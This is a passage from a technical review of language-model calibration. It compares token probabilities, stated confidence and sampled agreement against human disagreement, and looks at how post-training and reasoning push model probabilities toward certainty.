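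The two scores can differ as much as AUROC and calibration error can. Suppose a model gives the most popular label 0.998 whenever people are unanimous and 0.98 whenever they split 60–40. Its variance correlates perfectly with theirs, but its probabilities for the contested cases are off by 0.38. In tests of 60 set-ups on three tasks, the paper found that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on checkable answers predicted disagreement worse, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback.

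More recent models track disagreement to some extent. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to write out a probability for every category. In one data set, five people had labelled each of 3,575 news sentences as factual, opinion or mixed. Among the sentences that each model labelled factual, a higher stated probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for "factual", and the same was true of opinion. Wang and Li found no such trend for "mixed", the category for sentences that fall between the other two.

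They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' probabilities and the human votes, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the news sentences, the average was between 0.130 and 0.162. It rose to between 0.259 and 0.303 when they kept only the model's top label and treated it as certain. Using the probabilities gave a smaller improvement on 2,235 online comments labelled for hate speech. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the divergence was 0.268 with the probabilities and 0.293 with only the top label.

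Beating the bare label is an easy test, however, because a bare label amounts to a probability of 1. On a data set with much disagreement, a model could get closer to the votes by stating 0.8 for every case. The rise in vote share within a category is better evidence, because a constant probability could not produce it.

In their main experiment, Wang and Li estimated quantities such as the difference in hate speech between platforms, using model labels for every text and human labels for a small sample. Keeping the model's probabilities instead of its bare labels reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% when they used the model's output directly as the prediction to be corrected, but by only 0.6% to 4.1% when they first fitted a prediction model to the human sample. The probabilities contain information about human judgement, but they add little once researchers have fitted a prediction model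 to some human labels.

Results for emotions are less favourable. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) treats both human and model judgements as distributions, and finds that models capture emotion labels but not the uncertainty about them. It also reports that language models generally struggled to predict disagreement in earlier research.

### Physicians and models on medical urgency

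*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge how soon a patient needs care. It uses four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians from a group of 20 rated each of 667 cases. The benchmark classes 217 of these cases as ambiguous because the physicians' ratings were far apart. In 70 of the ambiguous cases, at least one physician would have kept the patient at home and another would have sent the patient to the emergency department.

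Linzmayer and colleagues had twelve models answer every case five times at a temperature of 1. They compared the share of answers at each urgency level, a form of sampled agreement, with the physicians' ratings. On the ambiguous cases, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.245 and 0.327, out of a maximum of 0.69. The Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the levels into account, was between 0.82 and 0.96, so matching the physicians' distribution would require moving a model's answers by almost a full level on average.

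Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the divergence from the physicians' ratings to 0.191, lower than for any single model. But the pooled answers were still far too concentrated. More than half named the same level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, whereas the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. The pooled answers were also more cautious, averaging about a third of a level more urgent.

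The contrast between 91.2% and 8.3% exaggerates the difference in three ways:

- Linzmayer and colleagues selected the cases because these particular physicians disagreed, so a new panel would probably disagree less.
- The physicians could choose a boundary between two levels, which counted as half a vote for each, but the models had to name one level.
- Five answers per model give only a rough picture of its distribution, and even a model with exactly the right probabilities would show some distance from the ratings.

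None of these is likely to explain a gap that large. The comparison covers only the ambiguous cases, so it does not show whether the models were less concentrated on those than on clear ones. The benchmark's "consensus" cases also include some disagreement. If three physicians choose "within 24 to 48 hours" and two choose "within weeks", the average distance between their ratings is 0.6, below the 0.75 required for the ambiguous group.

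A model may be able to describe an ambiguity that its label doesn't show. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings for each ambiguous case and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. An independent emergency physician reviewed 20 of the most contested cases and rated the explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with the chosen level in only 10. In one case, a patient had pupils of unequal size after a blow to the head. The physician and the model agreed that the decision depended on whether the difference was new, but the physician would have sent the patient to the emergency department, while the model chose monitoring at home.

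This is encouraging for systems that ask a model to write down what is unclear, but GPT-5.4 had already been told that the physicians disagreed. To check whether it would invent a reason for any disagreement, Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 cases on which the physicians had agreed completely and attached made-up ratings that conflicted. GPT-5.4 kept the right level in 32 cases, but the false ratings may have changed its answer in the other eight.

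The answer format also changes which errors a model makes. On 527 clear cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the labels models chose with the urgency of the advice they gave in ordinary conversation, as judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 was right 77.2% of the time in both formats. When choosing labels, it overstated the urgency in 14.2% of cases and understated it in 8.5%. In conversation, it overstated the urgency in 4.9% and understated it in 17.8%. All 12 models shifted toward lower urgency in conversation. A model's confidence score for its label therefore can't be applied to the advice it gives a patient. The comparison covered only clear cases, so the size of the shift on ambiguous ones is unknown.

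### Disagreement between models

An operator who doesn't trust one model's confidence can label the same case with several models and check whether the labels differ. Tomov and colleagues proved that this can't reveal the right probability in general, but it may still work for particular tasks.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 political texts for each. The three authors labelled every text independently, and 13 models applied the same written instructions. The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the authors, and they also contradicted the authors more often on those texts. Overall, except for one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other.

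Nakamura and colleagues conclude that texts and instructions are a source of disagreement for both people and models, so a model that contradicts a human label is not necessarily wrong. When they clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. One weakness is that they drafted most of the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which may have produced wording that suits language models, but they got the same main results with the original, more detailed instructions from three other papers. The study measured labels, not confidence, so it doesn't show whether any single model would have shown uncertainty.

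The results are less favourable for image classifiers. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested eight neural networks on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 50 human labels each, and 3,572 pictures of faces, with up to ten labels each for the emotion shown. All eight networks chose the same label for 93% of the photographs on which people were unanimous, and for 78% of those on which people disagreed. The networks all agreed but people disagreed on 50.4% of all the photographs and 33.5% of all the faces.

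The 50.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement. If each of 50 people accidentally mislabels 1% of clear photographs, about 40% of those photographs will have at least one dissenting vote. Most of the networks were wrong on only eight of the 5,044 photographs in question. The faces are a better test of ambiguity, and most of the networks missed the majority label on 103 of 1,195 faces.

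Measuring the degree of disagreement avoids the problem of single dissenting votes. The rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and the spread of human votes was 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces. Singh and Pakrashi also tried a threshold of 0.95 on the networks' average confidence, which 84.0% of the photographs and 49.1% of the faces exceeded. Above the threshold, human disagreement averaged 0.057 for the photographs, compared with 0.075 for all photographs, and 0.156 for the faces, compared with 0.247 for all faces. The threshold helped somewhat with the faces but very little with the photographs. These averages imply that the cases above it, which would be automated, contain about 31% of all the human disagreement on faces and 64% of that on photographs.

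Singh and Pakrashi suggest that training explains much of this. The networks learned from one label per image, which gave them no information about how people's votes divide. Eight networks trained on the same labels are also likely to make the same choices, whereas Nakamura and colleagues used models from several developers. However, the three models pooled in *AcuityBench* came from three companies and still mostly agreed on cases that divided the physicians.

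### Firm answers in opposite directions

Models can also give firm answers that contradict each other. In *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B sorted 832 conditions by whether a fixed computer check could settle them or applying them required judgement. This decision comes before many escalations. For example, a check can settle "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", but "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement.

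On clear examples, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 for each pair of models. On 231 conditions taken from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classed 41 of the conditions as checkable, and Llama 145.

Rhodes then reworded the conditions without changing their meaning and counted how often each model's label changed. One method used paraphrases written by another model, and the other put the original text into fixed, neutral templates. "Contested" conditions are those on which the four models had disagreed.

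| Model | Paraphrase: contested / clear | Template: contested / clear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% / 6% | 33% / 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% / 8% | 44% / 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% / 8% | 13% / 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% / 10% | 20% / 27% |

The models gave decisive and opposite labels, and often reversed them after a harmless rewording. Rhodes argues that ambiguity alone can't explain these results. If it could, the models would hedge, none would lean consistently in one direction, and each would give the same answer after the rewording.

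The argument is weaker than it looks, because the instructions forbade hedging and Rhodes recorded no probabilities. At a temperature of 0, a model returns the label with the higher raw score, however small the gap. A gap of 0.1 (a probability of 52%) therefore produces the same unhedged label as a gap of 6.2 (99.8%). A slight change in wording could easily reverse the label when the gap is 0.1, but when the gap is 6.2 it would have to shift the gap by more than 6.2. The reversals could therefore come from models whose probabilities were appropriately close to one half, or from models that were nearly certain each time and very unstable, and token probabilities would distinguish the two.

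The models' opposite leanings are also compatible with the conditions being ambiguous. GPT-4o called 41 conditions checkable, and Llama gave 39 of them the same label. The two models seem to have ranked the conditions in a similar order but drawn the line in different places, as a strict and a lenient annotator would. Only one person labelled the human comparison set of 53 FINRA rules, so the study can't show whether people would have disagreed about the same conditions.

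Rhodes concedes that some conditions have no right answer, but points out that a single model's firm label is then meaningless. Whatever causes the models to disagree, an operator who sees only GPT-4o's label cannot know that Llama would have given the opposite one.

Ambiguity is a poorer explanation for the results on 73 rules from a working credit agent, a program that takes actions on loan accounts. All four models leaned towards calling these rules checkable. They were unanimous on 41, and seven of those actually required judgement, so comparing the models' labels would not have exposed the errors. (The count treats rules marked as needing both a check and judgement as judgement rules.)

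More detailed instructions made the models agree more without making them reliable. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples, the share of contested conditions fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. But the models were right on only 57.7% of the 71 conditions on which they newly agreed, compared with 88.8% of those on which they had already agreed. Both figures are approximate because the reference answers came from another language model. Even so, they are a reason for caution about the improvement Nakamura and colleagues found after clarifying their instructions, since higher agreement alone doesn't show that the labels are better.

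People's labels also depend on how a task is set up. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares how much the share of tweets that people and language models labelled offensive or hateful varied between versions of the same task. For people, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For models, it was 4.6 and 5.1, although they were not given the same versions as the people. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7. Some of the difference between human and model labels therefore comes from task design, and a comparison under one design can't separate that part from real ambiguity in the text.

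## Experiments on what pushes the probability towards certainty

A forced choice between labels can inflate a probability, but it cannot explain why a model becomes more certain about the same labels after further training or after writing out its reasoning. Researchers have tested both of these causes, and also whether a model rates an answer more highly when it is presented as the model's own.

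### Why rewards concentrate probability

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of ordinary text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference training, which favours answers that people prefer or that a scoring model rates higher. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

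Pretraining minimises log loss, which is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence would lower its loss. Suppose a model gives its answers 70% on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right. Lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and pretraining is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. (That last step is a plausible assumption, not part of the proof.)

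Rewards have a different effect. Take a support message on which agents split 60 to 40, and suppose a model earns 1 point if its label matches that of a randomly drawn agent and 0 otherwise. If it chooses Billing with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The expected reward is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model to certainty even though the reward accurately reflects the agents' disagreement. Log loss on the same votes would lead it to 0.6. If the reward depends on the majority label instead, the expected reward is p, and the push towards certainty is five times as strong.

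Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the general claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, unless training explicitly rewards variety, the best strategy puts all the probability on a single correct response. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because if several responses earn the full reward, any mixture of them earns it too. The reward therefore favours neither settling on one of these responses nor spreading probability across them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) attributes poor calibration to the same kind of reward, because it does not penalise guessing, and adds a calibration term that reverses the effect.

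Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the probability only slightly below 1. At the optimum under the usual penalty, the gap between the raw scores grows by the difference in reward divided by the weight of the penalty. A model that starts with 60% for Billing has a gap of 0.41. If the reward favours Billing by 0.58 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the gap grows to 6.2 and the probability to 99.8%.

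### Models before and after post-training

The best-known early evidence that post-training worsens calibration is a plot in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the post-trained model was clearly worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report for the effect, and argues that the effect will continue as long as developers optimise accuracy without measuring calibration.

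Instruction tuning worsens calibration in newer models too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a small and a large model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned versions. It rose to 0.220 when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. Most of the increase therefore came from the training and only a little from the chat template. The total increase varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma.

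Comparing the stages of post-training supports the explanation based on rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model, using agreement among sampled answers as the measure of confidence. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the version with added preference training. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first token fell steadily during preference training of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even though its accuracy improved.

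Except for the Pythia test, which did not score answers as right or wrong, these experiments used questions with one right answer. A model that becomes more certain on such questions might still give probabilities well short of certainty on cases where people disagree.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested models on tasks with several valid answers by asking them to pick options at random with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They compared 200 answers with the target probabilities, measuring the distance as in DistCE. For OLMo-2, whose developer publishes every training stage, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning worsened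 the match here too, which the explanation based on rewards does not predict.

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, then added different fractions of the change back to the base model. With the prompt held fixed, the distance for Qwen2.5 grew from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Further pretraining on code did not increase the distance, which was 0.168 for the version of Qwen2.5 trained this way, 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned one.

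This is only indirect evidence about ambiguous cases, because a classifier doesn't have to draw labels at random. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to ambiguous cases, with tasks such as predicting how a particular person answered a survey question, given some of that person's other answers. Instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy barely changed with instruction tuning, from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual answers therefore fell from 22% to 1.7%. For Llama 3.1, it fell only from 21% to 17%.

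The result is not universal. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared OLMo-2's probabilities with the spread of survey answers. Post-training worsened the match on two surveys and improved it on a third. The match can improve if training moves probability towards the answer that most people give. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched human behaviour less well than their base models in almost every comparison, and that the gap grew across generations of Qwen.

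Post-training seems to hide information about uncertainty more than it destroys it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70–30 split, it chose A in all 200 answers, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in base models' activations that tracks confidence. Adding this direction to the activations of the instruction-tuned versions changed the confidence they stated, so it had survived instruction tuning.

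### When the label only repeats the reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has usually reached a conclusion by the time it writes the label. The token probability then measures how clearly the reasoning points to that label. Over all the reasoning texts the model might write,

p(Billing) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(Billing | reasoning)

An operator who reads the token probability after one text sees only the probability of the answer given that text. Suppose the model argues for Billing in 60% of runs and for Cancellation in 40%, and always gives its conclusion a probability of 0.998. The overall probability of Billing is 0.6 × 0.998 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 0.60, but in every run the operator sees 99.8% for whichever category the model argued for.

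Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found near-certain probabilities in three Qwen3 models. They sampled 64 answers per case on content moderation and common-sense questions. The models gave their chosen label a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of answers, depending on the model and task, whether or not the label was right. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written about a different case, where it had chosen the opposite label. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

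This also explains why reinforcement learning did not fix the problem. It can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives, and hardly any of those answers had moderate probabilities. On a moderation data set, supervised training on labels reduced the ECE of the largest model from 0.173 to 0.039, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 0.107. However, the supervised model answered directly and the other one reasoned first, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

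Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed, and found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through school maths problems. The models' most common answer was almost always right, but many individual runs ended in a different one. Uncertainty that is missing from the token probability can therefore still show up as variation between runs.

### The cost of reasoning at a strict threshold

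In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects working thresholds. Their classifiers judged whether a text was unsafe, or whether an answer was a hallucination, meaning unsupported by the source document. Each model did the task with and without reasoning, and in both cases the score was the token probability of the label. They report accuracy, and also recall at a 1% false positive rate. For the safety task, this recall is the share of unsafe texts the classifier catches when the threshold is set so that it flags at most 1% of safe texts.

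| Model and task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B, hallucination | 76.4% | 86.5% | 55.9% | 52.7% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

If the safety classifier judged 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts and raised ten false alarms, it would catch 400 of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 138 with it. Its accuracy is higher with reasoning, though, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would turn reasoning on.

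Without reasoning, many of the safety classifier's scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, especially for texts it misclassified. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Recall fell because reasoning moved some safe texts to the top of the ranking along with unsafe ones. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier flagged 15.3% of safe texts, many of them with near-certainty, and a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of these also excluded most of the unsafe texts. Polarisation alone would not have reduced recall, because if the scores had kept their order, the operator could have moved the threshold and caught exactly the same texts.

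Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each word and read the probability at that point. One harmless prompt asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" was 9% at the start and 99% by the end, after the reasoning had turned to people who might fall for get-rich-quick schemes. On average, the probability rose in the same way across all false positives. Selection explains some of that rise, because a false positive must by definition end above 50%, but it doesn't explain why the averages came close to 100%.

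Reasoning sometimes helped. On questions about Covid-19 research, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model made few false positive errors. Averaging QwQ-32B's scores with and without reasoning gave a recall of 58.0% on the whole hallucination task, higher than either mode alone. In the safety task, reasoning raised recall based on QwQ-32B's stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5%. With the same prompts, it lowered recall based on token probabilities from 30.6% to 16.8%.

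Every text in this study had one reference label, so the results do not show how reasoning affects cases on which people disagree. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per case. After reasoning, the probabilities from nearly all of the seven reasoning models moved slightly closer to the human label distribution. On one part of the data, a Qwen3 model's average divergence from that distribution fell from 0.093 to 0.080, even though its accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%.

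They also gave each model reasoning written by the others. On the same part of the data, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence from the human votes. Which model read the text accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence. So the reasoning determined the top label, and the model largely determined how much probability the other labels kept. The main results don't use the standard softmax, so they can't show how close to 1 an operator's probability would be, although a check with the standard softmax found the same split between the influence of the text and that of the model.

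Other evidence suggests that how reasoning models are trained matters more than the reasoning itself. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested how well reasoning models and comparable chat models predict the annotators' split on cases with strong disagreement. The reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 comparisons, while step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models in 70%. In most of a small sample of cases, the reasoning models made predictions as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but most of the models it tested were instead trained to imitate the written output of a model trained that way. It also measured predictions about annotators, which can differ from a model's confidence in its own label.

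### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A model may also be more confident in an answer because it appears in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asking the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so most of the answers attributed to a model were ones it would not have chosen. They measured confidence as the token probability of "true", as a stated percentage and on a seven-step verbal scale. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

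| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect was close to zero for the larger Llama's stated confidence. On school maths problems, it was only 1.6 to 3.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and about 1 point for Qwen3 30B's stated confidence. The direction is consistent, but the size depends so heavily on the model, the task and the way of asking that an operator would have to measure it.

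The extra confidence was unjustified. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the average expected calibration error on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26.

Authorship may not be the only cause of the difference, because the prompt wording also changed. The prompt for the stated percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

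This bias can affect a system that asks a model to review its own label, but not a token probability read at the moment of classification, because there is no earlier answer at that point. All the tests used questions with one right answer, so they don't show whether a model would also stick to its own label more strongly on messages that trained agents label differently.

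## Experiments that compare token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated sampling

An operator choosing among token probability, stated confidence and sampled agreement needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. The score must also take enough different values for the operator to control how many cases to escalate.

### Stated confidence in the chat models of 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared chat models' stated confidence with the agreement among their sampled answers, although later studies often cite it as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. It tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Many chat models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers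 drew ten answers per question and used the share that gave the most common answer.

The table shows the results for GPT-4. Selective accuracy is accuracy averaged over different cutoffs, from keeping only the most confident answers to keeping all of them. Unlike AUROC, it also rises when the model simply gets more questions right.

| Questions | ECE, sampled agreement | ECE, stated confidence | Selective accuracy, sampled agreement | Selective accuracy, stated confidence |
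|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| Misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.462 | 0.622 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three sets, but it clearly improved selective accuracy only on the misconception questions. A model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it in all ten answers, which makes sampled agreement misleading on those questions. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence on the science questions from 0.201 to 0.056. Having ChatGPT reason step by step before answering did not improve its calibration.

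Stated confidence did not have this advantage in every model. On the science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled agreement (0.265 against 0.216) and had lower selective accuracy (0.663 against 0.786). Llama 2's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled agreement on all three question sets but had lower selective accuracy on trivia and science.

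An answer with a probability of 0.93 will come up in all ten samples 48% of the time, and it then looks the same as one with a probability of 0.998. But drawing 20 answers from ChatGPT didn't noticeably improve calibration, so the small sample doesn't explain the overconfidence. Claude's sampling settings added to the problem by restricting each draw to the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, so a one-token answer with a probability above 0.7 would come up every time.

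### Later results that conflict

Token probabilities did much better in a test on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025), nine models wrote the letter of an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100, with no reasoning. The AUROC of the letter's token probability ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 and was lower than the token probability's for all nine models. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.52 to 0.68.) Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that token scores did better than stated confidence.

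The reported rates imply that the best threshold on GPT-4o's token probability would automate 72% of its answers, with 2% of those wrong. The best threshold on its stated confidence would automate 62%, with 5% of those wrong. The token-probability threshold was 100% after rounding, so an answer with a probability of 99.8% could fall above or below it.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, made the opposite recommendation. They had seven open models judge whether students' answers met a grading criterion, using one set of long chemistry answers and two sets of short answers on science and electronics. Stated confidence had the lowest average expected calibration error, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five answers from the model and 0.235 for token probability.

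*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study, also favours stated confidence over token probability. Its main comparison uses the open model Qwen3-32B on four data sets covering sentiment, products and question topics.

| Task and models | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated | AUROC: sampled | ECE: token | ECE: stated | ECE: sampled |
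|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.70 | not tested | below 0.10 | below 0.10 | not tested |
| Grading chemistry, four large models | 0.644 | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.218 |
| Grading science, four large models | 0.657 | 0.639 | 0.550 | 0.215 | 0.121 | 0.198 |
| Grading electronics, four large models | 0.618 | 0.635 | 0.539 | 0.262 | 0.156 | 0.249 |
| Four classification tasks, Qwen3-32B | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.573 | 0.283 | 0.235 | 0.296 |

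(The medical study used a variant of ECE with bins that adapt to the data.)

Sampled agreement had the lowest AUROC in every row that includes it, even though it needs four or five answers per case. Choosing between token probability and stated confidence is harder.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. In the grading study, stated confidence was better calibrated on all three data sets, but the large models' token probabilities ranked answers better on two of them. Cook and Song's averages show the same trade-off.

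The token probabilities in the grading study were badly calibrated because nearly all of them were close to 1. When a score is too high in every bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average minus the accuracy. The large models graded 74.4% of the chemistry answers correctly and had an ECE of 0.250, so their average token probability was about 0.99. An operator who trusted these probabilities would escalate almost nothing. Still, the small differences between them separated correct grades from incorrect ones slightly better than stated confidence did. The usual recalibration methods can lower the average probability, but they can't improve how well the probabilities rank correct grades above incorrect ones.

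It probably also matters whether a model reasons before answering. Four of the seven grading models write out reasoning before their verdict, and Yaldiz and colleagues found that the token probability then mostly reflects the conclusion already reached in the reasoning. The models in the medical test wrote the answer letter immediately. In the grading study, the highest AUROC, 0.728, also came from the token probabilities of a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning. The same model's stated confidence reached 0.655 on the same data.

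In the medical test, both kinds of score tended to be more informative for more accurate models. Token probability was much less informative for small models on exam questions from mainland China, where its AUROC was 0.56 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smallest Llama. The averages in the Amazon comparison come from Qwen3-32B alone, so they can't show whether the result depends on the model.

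The tasks also differ in how predictable the errors are. Medical exam questions have one validated answer, whereas two teachers may disagree about whether a vague explanation meets a criterion. If every answer split teachers 75 to 25, a score that matched the split exactly would be 0.75 for every answer, and its AUROC against one teacher's grades would be 0.5. The grading study used one reference label per answer, so it can't show how much of the low AUROC comes from disagreement between teachers.

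A low AUROC is a bigger problem when the error limit is strict. With a limit of 5% errors, the best runs could automatically grade only 11.5% of the short science answers with GPT-OSS-120B and 19.5% with Llama 3.3 70B, both using stated confidence. The set has 10,804 answers, so at 19.5% the model would grade about 2,100, up to 105 of them wrongly, and teachers would have to grade the other 8,700.

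The medical results look much better partly because GPT-4o started with fewer errors. Keeping only the answers above a threshold multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers kept, divided by the share of wrong answers kept. For GPT-4o's token probability, those shares were 79% and 13%, which raised the odds from about 8 to 1 to about 49 to 1. The two graders started at 79% accuracy, or odds of 3.8 to 1. For them to reach 95% accuracy, or 19 to 1, right answers would have to pass the threshold five times as often as wrong ones.

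These coverage figures are probably optimistic, because neither study set its thresholds on one set of answers and tested them on another.

### How many thresholds a score allows

Stated confidence can rank cases well and still give an operator few thresholds to choose from. It tends to cluster on a handful of round numbers, and all cases with the same value fall on the same side of any threshold. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted the distinct values in 25 combinations of a model and a set of yes-or-no questions. Stated confidence took between 1 and 13 values, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared the most common value.

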